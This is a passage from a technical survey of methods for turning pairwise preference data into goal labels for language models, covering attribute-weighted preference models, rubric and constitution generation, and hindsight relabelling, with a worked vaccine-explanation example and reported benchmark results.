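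The next step is to learn how much each attribute matters in each community. A preference model takes a post and a comment and combines its own representation of the text with those of the 19 attribute predictors. The predictors' weights depend on the text and add up to 1. The model is trained to predict which of two comments received more net votes. During training, the attribute information is hidden increasingly often so that the finished model can work without the predictors.

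Li and colleagues tested the model on 45 communities, where it predicted the preferred comment 84.9% of the time on average. The model without attributes reached 83.7%, so the attributes added 1.2 percentage points. A model that received the attribute scores alongside the text reached 84.0%. GPT-4o, which was not trained on the communities' votes, reached 57.9%. On comments from a later month, accuracy fell to 69.3%, compared with 68.0% for the model without attributes.

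The learned weights often look plausible. Verbosity matters most in a community where historians write long answers, and sarcasm matters most in one about following bad instructions to the letter. But all the weights are positive, so they show how much the model uses an attribute, not whether the community likes it.

Li and colleagues checked some of the weights for the history community. People's ratings of stimulation, which the model weighted heavily, had a correlation of 0.10 with the community's preferences. For security and power, which had low weights, the correlations were −0.04 and −0.06. With only 100 comment pairs per attribute, the uncertainty in each correlation is about 0.1, so the differences could easily be chance. Verbosity, measured by character count, had a correlation of 0.12. The researchers acknowledge that people haven't directly validated the model's learned attribute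 dimensions.

The predictors are more useful for goal labels than the weights, because each one scores a single output for a named attribute. However, their high accuracy shows only that they can recognise the large model's rewrites, which don't always isolate the attribute. In one published example about supportiveness, the least supportive version has 57 words, the neutral one has 18, and the most supportive has 49. The least supportive version is also much ruder. A predictor trained on such examples may partly measure politeness or emotional intensity.

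The scores also have no natural threshold. Each pair compares two versions of the same comment, which leaves an undetermined constant for each comment, just as ordinary preferences leave one for each prompt. In the synthetic data, the large model wrote each version to match a specific level from 1 to 5, but training on pairs uses only the order of these levels. A developer could train a model to predict the level itself, but "level 4" would then be defined by what the large model wrote when asked for a 4.

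### The average preferred reply as a goal

A goal can also be a point in a model's embedding space, so naming attributes isn't strictly necessary. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) uses the average embedding of preferred outputs as the goal.

They first train a reward model with the usual comparison loss and an additional objective based on the cosine similarity between embeddings, which ranges from −1 to 1. For each pair of replies, this objective increases the similarity between a point partway through the preferred reply and a later point in the same reply. It also decreases the similarity between a point in the preferred reply and one in the rejected reply.

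The goal is then the average of the last-token embeddings of all preferred replies in the training data. The program can compare this goal with the embedding at any point in a new reply, so it can evaluate the reply before it is finished.

In the mathematics experiments, the preferred outputs were correct solutions and the rejected outputs were incorrect ones, so the goal was an average correct solution. Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions to each problem and discarded those whose similarity to the goal fell below zero at any token. They then chose the most common answer among the rest.

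| Test | Accuracy of majority vote, before and after filtering | Correct solutions, before and after filtering | Solutions discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.8% → 86.0% | 74.9% → 84.0% | 35.9% |
| MATH | 55.6% → 59.6% | 40.2% → 52.0% | 65.6% |

This is a satisfaction check with a threshold of zero, and it contains information about correctness. But on MATH, the harder test, nearly half of the solutions that passed were wrong. The filter kept 34.4% of the solutions, while 40.2% were correct, so it must also have discarded some correct ones.

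The threshold of zero has some meaning here because the winners in training were actually correct. The additional objective treats pairs of points from a winner as positive examples and pairs from a winner and a loser as negative ones. With ordinary human preferences, a threshold of zero would at best separate replies that resemble winners from replies that don't, which has the same problem as labelling every winner a success.

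For their steering experiment, Nath and colleagues trained the reward model on Anthropic's dialogues but used a different goal, the average embedding of 20 replies that people had rated highly for helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. This goal came from absolute ratings, not comparisons. As Llama 3 8B Instruct generated text, they favoured continuations whose embeddings were closer to the goal. GPT-4 then compared the results with text from a version of the model fine-tuned on the same 20 replies.

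| Criterion | Steered replies preferred | Fine-tuned model's replies preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| Correctness | 56.1% | 43.9% |
| Coherence | 58.3% | 41.8% |
| Complexity | 60.8% | 39.2% |

Steering improved all four qualities together, using the same 20 examples to define the goal for all of them. Because no quality had its own goal, the experiment doesn't show whether a user could ask for more complexity while keeping the other qualities fixed.

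An average embedding represents whatever its examples share, which may include length, format and topic as well as quality. If some preferred outputs are simple and others are accurate, the average may lie between the two groups and represent neither well. Choosing examples of a single attribute would make the goal clearer, but someone would first have to judge which outputs have that attribute.

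### A separate comparison for each attribute

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by asking raters which reply is simpler and, separately, which is more accurate. For the vaccine pair, the rater would pick A for simplicity and B for accuracy, so developers wouldn't have to infer both judgments from the overall preference for A.

Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi (2024) study data of this kind in *Multi-Attribute Preferences* and apply their method to consumers' preferences for eba, a food made from cassava. Each attribute has its own Bradley–Terry scores, so an item can rank first for taste and last for smell. Even if two attributes always rise together, the answers show which attribute each judgement was meant to assess.

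A rater's answer about one attribute can still influence their answer about another. Someone who likes A for its simplicity may judge its accuracy too generously. Raters also have more work, since five attributes require five judgements per pair.

Hermes and colleagues reduce the amount of data needed for one main attribute by also using comparisons for other attributes. They first fit a single set of scores to the pooled comparisons for the main attribute and any others that seem to help predict it. They then correct these scores using only the comparisons for the main attribute, with a penalty on large corrections. Pooling can help when the attributes produce similar rankings. But a strong penalty keeps the final scores close to the pooled ones, so scores for accuracy could again partly reflect simplicity. A developer who needs separate goal labels should therefore be cautious about pooling.

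Separate comparisons don't provide a threshold either. Hermes and colleagues make the scores for each attribute add up to zero, so a positive accuracy score again means only "better than the average of the set". In the vaccine example, the rater's two answers show that A is simpler and B is more accurate, but not that a ten-year-old could follow A or that B is accurate enough to give to a child. Each attribute needs its own anchor, such as a few replies that raters have judged just simple enough or just accurate enough.

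## Writing the inferred goal as a principle or rubric

A developer can also show a language model the vaccine pair, tell it that A won, and ask why. The model answers in words, such as "prefer the reply that a ten-year-old could follow", so the answer can be used directly in a prompt as a goal, unlike a regression weight or a direction in embedding space. Some researchers look for a few principles that explain a whole dataset, while others write a separate rubric for each prompt.

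### Principles for a whole dataset

In constitutional AI, a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgements to the constitution. Among all constitutions c with at most n principles, they look for the one that maximises

agreement(p<sub>o</sub>, p<sub>M</sub>(c))

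Here p<sub>o</sub> stands for the raters' original choices and p<sub>M</sub>(c) for the choices that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. Nobody can try every possible constitution, so the algorithm narrows the search in five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
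2. The program clusters principles that have similar embeddings.
3. It removes near-duplicates by keeping one random principle from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and answers that it favours the first output, favours the second, or isn't relevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

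Suppose there are 65 pairs. "Select the simpler output" is relevant to 40 of them and matches the rater's choice in 28, so its net score is 28 − 12 = 16. "Select the shorter output" is relevant to 60 and matches in 33, so its net score is 33 − 27 = 6. Both principles might explain why vaccine reply A won, but the other pairs give more support to simplicity.

Findeis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial datasets of 30 pairs whose preferences followed known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitutions often came close to these principles. The researchers then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They derived constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the human judges about equally often with and without a constitution, because it already shared most of their preferences.

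A harder test flipped every label, so that the constitution had to describe the opposite of what people liked. GPT-4o's choices matched 66% of the flipped labels when it followed the constitution and 27% when it just picked the better output. With 324 pairs for each half of the experiment, the figures were 61% and 34%. The constitutions therefore carried information about the labels, but not all of it, since reversing every choice behind the 27% figure would have matched about 73%.

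GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the flipped labels when given the same constitutions, while Anthropic's Claude models could use them with some loss. Two language models could therefore follow the same written principle and give the same output different goal labels. Findeis and colleagues call a constitution a "lossy" and non-unique summary of the data. Several lists of principles can fit the same choices, just as several sets of scores can.

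### A common set of preferences

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for reasons that recur across many people's choices. They took 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, all in English, with a single question and a clear winner. GPT-4o read each pair of responses and the person's choice, and listed preferences that could explain it. This produced 4,469 different phrases, which GPT-4o sorted into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that occurred in at least 1% of comparisons. Clarity occurred in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

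These 21 categories contain more than 89% of the 4,469 phrases. Vodrahalli and colleagues say the categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people, which is a much stronger claim. The figure is a share of reasons written by a language model, and it doesn't measure how many choices the categories would predict. For example, thoroughness and conciseness are both on the list, and they will often favour different replies.

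The researchers also asked 50 people to explain choices that others had made. Each person saw 20 pairs, was told which reply had won, and could tick any of six reasons. One was GPT-4o's reason for that pair, four came from increasingly wide pools of other reasons, and the last was "other reason(s)". People ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" 8.35% of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the categories cover over 90% of real human preferences. But these people were guessing at strangers' motives with a plausible answer in front of them, so the result shows only that GPT-4o's explanations are believable. It is weaker evidence than the explanations that raters gave for their own choices in the Community Alignment dataset.

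### A rubric for each prompt

A principle can fit a dataset well and still be wrong about a particular pair. "Select the more accurate output" might reproduce 70% of the choices in a dataset, but it would pick B in the vaccine pair. A rubric written for the vaccine prompt alone can be more specific.

In *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, then writes a rubric of criteria that distinguish the two replies. The criteria include "hard rules", which the prompt states explicitly, such as a word limit, and "principles", which describe more general qualities, such as sound reasoning.

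The same language model then judges the pair again using the rubric. The researchers keep the rubric in the dataset only if the model picks the reply that originally won. When a prompt has more than two ranked replies, the model must judge at least half of the pairs correctly with the rubric, and the researchers keep only the correctly judged pairs.

The surviving rubrics are used to train two models. One learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other learns to choose between two replies using a rubric. Together they form a reward model, Rubric-RM. With 8 billion parameters in each part, it averaged 70.1% on ten tests of choosing the better reply, and 73.0% when five judgements were combined by majority vote. The best competing model with 7 billion parameters averaged 61.7%. The untrained base model averaged 57.7% when asked to write and apply its own rubrics, so most of the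 benefit came from training on the filtered data rather than from using a rubric.

One test prompt specifies a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges chose a reply that exceeded this limit. Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule and rejected the reply.

Many of the preferences behind these rubrics did not come directly from people. For UltraFeedback, Liu and colleagues derived preferences from the replies with the highest and lowest scores, and for scientific and medical questions, reward models ranked the replies. A rubric that reproduces such a label may describe what the reward model scores highly rather than what people prefer.

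### What the consistency filter can't tell apart

Suppose vaccine reply A has 80 words and reply B has 180. A language model given the result that A won might write the rubric "suitable for a child" or "under 100 words". A judge who follows either rubric will pick A, so both pass the filter. Passing the filter doesn't show which one was the rater's reason, because each rubric is tested on the same pair it was written to explain.

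Inverse Constitutional AI tests each principle on the whole dataset, so it can use other pairs to distinguish between criteria that fit the same pair. A rubric for a single prompt is more precise, but its test is much weaker because it can usually be checked against only one pair.

A goal label based on the wrong reason can still be true, since A does have fewer than 100 words. The error does harm when a developer treats the criterion as the standard for a good answer. An 80-word explanation full of immunological jargon would then pass, while a clear 150-word one would fail.

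The filter also tests the rubric and the judge together, so a rubric that has no effect will pass if the judge would have picked A anyway. Suppose half of all rubrics state the rater's reason and always lead the judge to the right answer, while the other half have no effect and the judge gets 75% of those pairs right without help. The filter keeps all of the first half and three quarters of the second, so the share of rubrics with the right reason rises only from 50% to 57%.

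Filtering can also remove useful criteria. "Contains no false medical claims" favours B, so a rubric that gives it much weight will contradict the label and fail the filter. The surviving rubric may have no criterion for accuracy, and A would then satisfy every criterion despite giving a child false information.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar check to rubrics for generated images and calls it a "weak safeguard". When a rubric fails, the model rewrites it and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. This rescues some good rubrics but also gives bad ones more chances to pass. If each attempt had an even chance of passing, about 88% of rubrics would pass within three attempts.

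### Training the writer and the judge in turn

Three methods from 2026 try to produce better rubrics from the same kind of preference data. One is Rubric-ARM, from *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It starts with a rubric writer and a judge trained on examples, as in OpenRubrics, and then improves both by reinforcement learning. While the rubric writer stays fixed, the judge earns a reward for picking the preferred reply, plus a smaller format reward for addressing every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to pick the preferred reply.

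This raised the average on the ten tests from Rubric-RM's 70.1% to 74.8%. When the researchers instead trained the writer before the judge in each round, the average was 72.4%, and accuracy on one test of precise instructions fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. Xu and colleagues explain that an unreliable judge makes the writer's training signal noisy, since a good rubric may get no reward if the judge misapplies it.

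Rubric-ARM in effect turns the consistency filter into a training objective. Training the writer on many prompts should discourage criteria that explain only one pair, because the writer must predict which criteria will matter without seeing the replies. But if shorter replies usually win in the training data, a criterion such as "under 100 words" will still earn a reward. The writer and judge could also learn to use wording in a way that works for them but differs slightly from how a human would read it.

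### Learning when a rubric is misleading

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, address the problem of rubrics that have no effect or do harm. They compare the judge's confidence with and without the rubric. If l is the reply that won and l̄ the reply that lost, the judge's margin is

m = log P(l) − log P(l̄)

A positive margin means the judge favours the winner. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin positive and higher than it was without a rubric. It counts as misleading if it makes the margin negative and lower than before.

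Suppose that, without a rubric, the judge gives A a 60% chance of being the better vaccine reply, so the margin is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. "Suitable for a child" raises the chance to 80% and the margin to 1.39, so this rubric is helpful. "Medically accurate" lowers the chance to 20% and the margin to −1.39. This rubric is misleading only in the sense that it points away from the label, since accuracy is a sensible requirement for an explanation of vaccines.

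For each training pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics, and the program keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. The rubric writer learns to favour helpful rubrics over misleading ones. The judge learns to recognise both kinds, and when it labels a rubric misleading, the program runs it again without a rubric.

The researchers had good reason to let the judge refuse a rubric. In a preliminary experiment, most rubrics that the base model wrote barely changed the judge's confidence. They then had GPT-5 grade rubrics on 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the worse reply often has the more attractive style. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, accuracy was 61.0% without a rubric, 74.7% with highly graded rubrics and 49.3% with poorly graded ones. Part of that gap came from the grading method, because GPT-5's grade depended partly on whether a rubric separated the chosen reply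 from the rejected one. But poorly graded rubrics made accuracy worse than having no rubric, which shows that judges follow bad rubrics.

On the full RM-Bench, C2 with Qwen3-8B was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.3% for a judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics. It averaged 78.5% over four benchmarks, about the same as the ordinary judge using rubrics from a model four times as large. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, C2 was right on 70% of the 300 pairs, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. The weaker of the two base models that Kawabata and Sugawara tested also sometimes rejected useful rubrics.

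### Describing each reply before contrasting them

CDRRM (Contrast-Driven Rubric Reward Model) changes how the model arrives at the criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model asked to write a rubric in a single step pads it with generic criteria. They randomly removed one to three criteria from each rubric in existing data and retrained the reward model, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. Many of the criteria were therefore redundant, either because they overlapped with others or because the judge was about as accurate without them.

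CDRRM first describes each reply separately. A language model selects the relevant dimensions, such as safety or logical consistency, and assesses the reply on each. The model must support every assessment with a passage from the reply and the matching requirement in the prompt. For the vaccine pair, it might quote A's claim that a vaccinated person can never catch the disease, and B's phrase "antibody titres". Another step compares the two descriptions and writes a short rubric from the differences. The rubric must then pass the same consistency filter that OpenRubrics uses.

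CDRRM trained its rubric writer on 3,000 examples and used an untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge. It averaged 85.8% over three benchmarks, compared with 79.0% for the same judge using rubrics written in one step and 76.4% without rubrics. The evidence step seems to matter more than having a rubric. On RM-Bench, this version scored 86.1%, close to C2's 87.8%. The two methods' gains over judging without rubrics are harder to compare, because C2's baseline had already been trained on preferences and CDRRM's had not.

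CDRRM's writer receives both replies, so it can write rules for their particular faults. In one example, a reply breaks off mid-sentence, and the rubric requires a complete summary that isn't cut off, which is a sensible rule for any summary. The same rubric also forbids headings and bullet points that the user didn't request. The losing reply contained them, but many users would accept them in another summary. The consistency filter can't separate the general rule from the more doubtful one, since both favour the same reply.

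### Starting from a known criterion

A developer can choose a criterion first and build preference pairs around it, instead of guessing the reason behind an existing preference. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* to avoid what they call attribution ambiguity, the uncertainty about which attribute decided a preference.

The CAPS method takes a criterion such as "cite primary sources" and has a language model write prompts for which that criterion may matter. Several models then produce 20 replies to each prompt. A judge model scores every reply from 1 to 10 on how well it meets the criterion. The same model also scores the reply's overall quality, in a separate request that doesn't mention the criterion. Each score is the median of three attempts.

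A reply satisfies the criterion if it scores above 7 and violates it if it scores below 7. The program leaves out replies that score exactly 7. It then compares the average overall quality of the two groups and keeps the prompt only if the satisfying group's average is higher by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A smaller difference suggests that the criterion hardly matters for this prompt. A larger one suggests that the replies differ in some trivial way, such as being in the wrong language.

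For each possible pair of a satisfying and a violating reply, let Δ<sub>A</sub> be the gap in criterion scores and Δ<sub>B</sub> the gap in overall quality. The attribution ratio is

AR = Δ<sub>A</sub> / max(Δ<sub>A</sub>, Δ<sub>B</sub>)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the criterion is "suitable for a ten-year-old", and two replies score 9 and 3 on it and 8 and 5 for overall quality. The gaps are 6 and 3, so the ratio is 1. If another two score 8 and 6 on the criterion but 9 and 4 overall, the gaps are 2 and 5, and the ratio is 0.4. CAPS requires at least 0.6, so it discards the second pair, in which something other than suitability for children must explain much of the difference in quality.

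The program ranks the remaining pairs by AR × Δ<sub>B</sub>, which simplifies to the smaller of the two gaps, so it favours pairs that differ clearly in both respects. The winner must also reach a minimum overall quality, so that it isn't merely less bad than the loser.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the criterion caused the difference in quality. If the child-friendly reply in the first pair is also much shorter, a judge might score the two replies 10 and 2 for "under 100 words". That gap of 8 would also give a ratio of 1. The ratio rules out pairs in which the criterion is too small a part of the difference, but it doesn't hold other attributes fixed. Wang and colleagues use it only to rank pairs, not to measure exactly how much of the difference the criterion caused.

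They trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting pairs with DPO and compared it with the same model trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3.

| Benchmark | CAPS pairs | Before training | HelpSteer3 | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict instruction following) | 20,000 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 20,000 | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing | 20,000 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |
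| HealthBench | 2,000 | 41.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| PLawBench (Chinese law) | 6,000 | 41.3 | 44.9 | 47.9 |

Each result comes from a single training run. The replies in the two datasets also came from different models, so better replies may explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs from the same pool of replies, and pairs with high ratios gave better results than an equal number of pairs with low ratios.

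An automatic method extracted the criteria for the 20,000 general pairs from HelpSteer3's preferences. CAPS produces new pairs for which the developer knows the intended reason, but it doesn't confirm that an extracted criterion was the original rater's reason. The legal criteria came from about 2,000 provisions of Chinese law, so they didn't require guessing a rater's reason.

### Judging a pair or checking one output

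Suppose a rubric for the vaccine prompt has four criteria, and reply A meets three of them while reply B meets two. A judge who compares the replies will pick A, but labeling whether each reply achieves the goal requires a pass mark, such as three criteria out of four. The preference doesn't determine that pass mark, just as it doesn't determine the success threshold for reward-model scores.

Individual criteria can need a pass mark too. "Suitable for a child" needs one because it doesn't specify how suitable a reply must be. "Under 100 words" already includes one, as many hard rules do, so a program can check a single reply against it. A principle such as "select the more polite output" can't be applied to a single reply until someone rewrites it. Rewriting it as "the output is polite" sets a higher standard than the comparison supports, since the winner may have been only slightly less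 rude.

Nearly all of these experiments tested rubrics and principles on pairs.

| Method | How the experiments used it | Judgement of a single output |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Choosing between two outputs | None |
| Common-preference study | Explaining choices between two outputs | None |
| OpenRubrics | Choosing between two outputs, then DPO | None |
| Rubric-ARM | Choosing between two outputs, then DPO and reinforcement learning | None |
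| C2 | Choosing between two outputs, then DPO | None |
| CDRRM | Choosing between two outputs | A description of each output, used only to write the rubric |
| Auto-Rubric as Reward | Choosing between two images, then reinforcement learning | None |
| CAPS | Building pairs for DPO | A score from 1 to 10 with a pass mark of 7 |

Reinforcement learning gives every output a reward, but that reward can still be comparative. In Rubric-ARM, it depends on whether a reply beats another reply from the same model. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* gives a fixed positive reward to the better of two images and a fixed negative one to the other, so one image earns a positive reward even if both are bad. Liu and colleagues list absolute scoring among the open problems for OpenRubrics.

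CAPS comes closest to producing goal labels, because it checks each reply against a stated criterion. However, the researchers chose the pass mark of 7 themselves rather than deriving it from preferences. CAPS also leaves the criterion out of the final training data, so the trained model never receives it as a goal. A developer of a goal-conditioned policy could instead keep the criterion and the label for each reply. They could then skip the test of whether the criterion improves overall quality, since a reply can achieve a goal without being better for it. But someone would still have to check that replies scoring 8 are suitable for a ten-year-old, for example by asking teachers to judge a sample one at a time.

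## Finding a goal that the losing output satisfied

Most of the methods so far look for the reason the winner won. Hindsight relabelling starts from the loser, here vaccine reply B, and pairs it with a request that it does answer. A reward model's score for B can serve as the goal, but a request in words would also describe what B achieved.

A new request is easiest to propose and check when the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The first methods for language models were built for such cases.

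### Where the result can be checked

Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (Zhang et al., 2023) checks outputs against an answer key. A language model attempts reasoning problems with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If the answer doesn't match the key, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem", which the output satisfies. Ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model to predict each output from its problem and instruction. An additional loss discourages the model from ignoring the instruction by making each output more probable with its own problem and instruction than with those of other examples in the batch.

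The average accuracy of the model FLAN-T5-large on 12 BigBench reasoning tasks rose from 27% to 68%. Imitating only the correct answers gave 56%, and reinforcement learning with the same answer key gave 35%. More than half of the lead over imitation came from two tasks that involve tracking objects as five or seven people swap them. On several other tasks, training on the wrong answers as well added little or nothing.

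"Generate a wrong answer" is a true label for every failure, but it leaves out what the output got right. The equivalent for reply B would be "write a bad explanation for a ten-year-old", which nobody would request.

*Replay Failures as Successes*, by a different team (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), uses more specific goals. Its method, Hindsight Instruction Replay, takes an instruction with several constraints and deletes the ones that a response failed. Suppose the request is for an explanation of vaccines that suits a ten-year-old, stays under 200 words and mentions that protection can fade. B has 180 words and mentions fading protection, but it doesn't suit a ten-year-old. Once the age constraint is deleted, B counts as a success.

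The original version stays in the training data as a failure, so the model trains on the same response failing under one instruction and succeeding under another. The difference between the two instructions identifies the constraint that the response missed. Rewarding the share of constraints met would be less informative, because B would score two thirds, the same as a response that suits a child and mentions fading protection but runs to 300 words.

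Simple rules check constraints such as length and format, and the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 judges constraints such as style. The model in training writes six responses to each instruction, and the program replays two of the failures. Early in training, the program favours failures in which the model's next-word predictions were less certain, to encourage variety. Later, it gives more weight to failures that met most of their constraints.

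The table shows average results over seven instruction-following tests. The first two methods after the untrained model use ordinary reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.8 | 52.5 | 61.2 |
| Reward only if all constraints are met | 50.7 | 57.5 | 65.9 |
| Reward for the share of constraints met | 51.4 | 58.3 | 66.6 |
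| Replay of random failures | 53.2 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Replay of selected failures | 55.0 | 61.9 | 69.0 |

Replaying random failures gives between half and about 70% of the full method's gain over the better of the two ordinary rewards, so replay itself matters at least as much as the choice of failures. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the outputs in both training and evaluation, which may have inflated the gains on style constraints. But Llama also improved from 79.1 with the share reward to 83.6 with replay on IFEval, whose constraints a program can check.

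Deleting constraints can be risky, because it treats every requirement as optional. Suppose the request also says "make no false claims" and reply A makes one. The program could replay A as a success for the same request without that constraint, and the model might learn that false claims are acceptable unless the user forbids them. If a response met none of its constraints, only the basic task would remain, such as "explain vaccines", and the published algorithm would reward the response without checking that it had done that task.

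*Spinning Straw into Gold*, a 2026 conference paper, presents Hindsight Supervised Learning, a method for training language model agents that carry out tasks in many steps. A second language model reads the record of each completed attempt and lists all the goals the agent achieved, including any that nobody had asked for. The agent then trains on the attempt paired with these goals. Because an attempt may achieve a goal inefficiently, the method masks irrelevant actions and weights examples differently. On ALFWorld, a simulated household, it outperformed baselines trained on the full dataset while using only a quarter of the demonstrations. The second model judges whether a goal was satisfied, which is less reliable than using an answer key, but it bases that judgment on a record of what the agent did.

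These methods rely on an answer key, a list of constraints or a record of events, and none of them starts from a pairwise preference. Hindsight Supervised Learning can improve an agent trained with DPO, which does use pairs, but it relabels one attempt at a time. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues suggested relabelling outputs by their percentile under a reward model, which would make some use of human comparisons, but they used the answer key in their experiments because human feedback is hard to collect.

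### A user who would have preferred the loser

For preference data, a language model can guess why someone might have preferred the losing output. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) expresses the reason as a persona, a one-sentence description of a type of user. The language model receives a prompt and two outputs, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and describes a user who would make that choice. Swapping the marks produces a persona for the output that actually lost. For reply B, this might be "The user is a biology student and prefers precise terminology".

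The researchers took 300 pairs of outputs from each of four datasets, which covered advice, Reddit answers, dialogues and memory aids for vocabulary. GPT-4o read each persona and picked the output that such a user would prefer. A persona counted as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended output. Llama 3.1 405B's personas were accurate 91% of the time, and accuracy differed by only 6 points between personas written for chosen outputs and those written for rejected ones. In a sample of 100 judgements, three PhD students agreed with GPT-4o 90% of the time.

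Three PhD students also rated 80 personas for the advice dataset, BeaverTails. They found the personas for rejected outputs about as plausible as those for chosen outputs, but thought those personas described slightly fewer people. So the rejected outputs in these pairs may often suit a real but less common need.

However, Balepur and colleagues had first removed harmful advice and Reddit answers with fewer than ten upvotes. Personas for outputs like these tend to describe someone who is unethical or likes misleading people. The results therefore apply only to reasonably good losing outputs.

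The accuracy test is also a comparison, so it doesn't show that the preferred output is good enough. A biology student might prefer B to A because A is childish and wrong, but still find B a poor explanation. In one published example, a user asks where to find legal advice about injury prevention, and the rejected answer recommends the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency. The inferred persona is direct and likes concise, specific sources. Such a person might appreciate the short answer but would probably still need to find a lawyer.

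Balepur and colleagues recognise that a persona can explain why someone would prefer the rejected output even if that output is not the best one for that person. They therefore trained their final models only on chosen outputs and the matching personas, and used the personas for rejected outputs as a harder test.

They also tried training on the rejected outputs, which is their closest experiment to hindsight relabelling. The results were generally better than those of the same methods without personas when they put examples in the prompt or used ordinary fine-tuning, but mostly worse with DPO. They suggest that DPO may have taught the model the faults that made people reject these outputs. This fits the earlier experiments that combined DPO with target scores, where the benefit came from losers with high scores.

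For the final models, Llama 3.1 405B wrote the personas, and Llama 3.1 8B learned to produce the chosen output from the prompt and persona. Another language model, Prometheus, compared the 8B model's outputs with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO, which received the same personas at test time but had not trained on them. The researchers combined Prometheus's judgments of personalisation and general quality into one score, where 0 means the two models are even and 100 means the new model wins every comparison that isn't a tie.

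The model trained on personas scored about 13 on personas for chosen outputs and 23 on personas for rejected outputs. The difference, which suggests that ordinary DPO is worse at serving less common needs, comes entirely from one dataset, Anthropic's dialogues. On the other two datasets in this test, the score averages about 18 for both kinds of persona.

Eight students then wrote 144 personas and rated the two models' answers. On the advice questions, the model trained on personas adapted to the students' personas significantly better than the other model and answered the questions equally well. On the dialogues, the improvement was small. Training on inferred personas can therefore prepare a model for personas that real people write, but this doesn't show that the rejected outputs would have satisfied anyone.

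### A context that reverses the preference

A persona is one kind of context, and a different context can reverse a preference. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, therefore split the prediction of a preference into two steps, finding the context and judging the outputs in that context. Let Δ<sub>c</sub> be the true difference in value between two outputs in the correct context c. Let Δ̂<sub>c</sub> be the model's estimate of that difference, and ĉ the context that the model guesses. The model's error is then at most

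|Δ<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>c</sub>| + |Δ̂<sub>c</sub> − Δ̂<sub>ĉ</sub>|

The first term comes from misjudging the outputs in the correct context, and the second from guessing the wrong context. Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 2 for a ten-year-old, and the model estimates 1.5. If the model wrongly assumes that the reader is a biology student, for whom it estimates −1, the total error is 3. The first term contributes 0.5 and the second contributes 2.5.

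To test the second step, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo create over 20,000 paired items. The items in each pair share a prompt and two outputs but have different contexts, which change the preferred output. The context is either a short criterion or a scenario that explains why the user wrote the prompt. In one example, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One output is preferred if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the other is preferred if the criterion is the economic impact on the food industry. People agreed with the intended preference for 97% of a sample of 100 items with criteria and 95% of a sample with scenarios.

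Without the context, a model can only guess, so accuracy is about 50%. The table shows accuracy with it.

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral 7B reward model, trained on reversals | 98.5% | 96.2% |

Training on reversals also raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on a separate dataset with a similar structure, so the model had learned more than the style of one dataset.

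The gain on real preferences depended on how the researchers obtained the context. On 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the model trained on reversals agreed with the human choice 77.2% of the time without a context. Agreement was 78.1% when GPT-4 inferred a context from the prompt and the two outputs, and 90.9% when GPT-4 was also given the winner. But a context written by a model that was told the winner can reveal which output won. In the extreme case described by Pitis and colleagues, the context names the preferred response, which makes the second step trivial. The consistency filter for rubrics has the same weakness.

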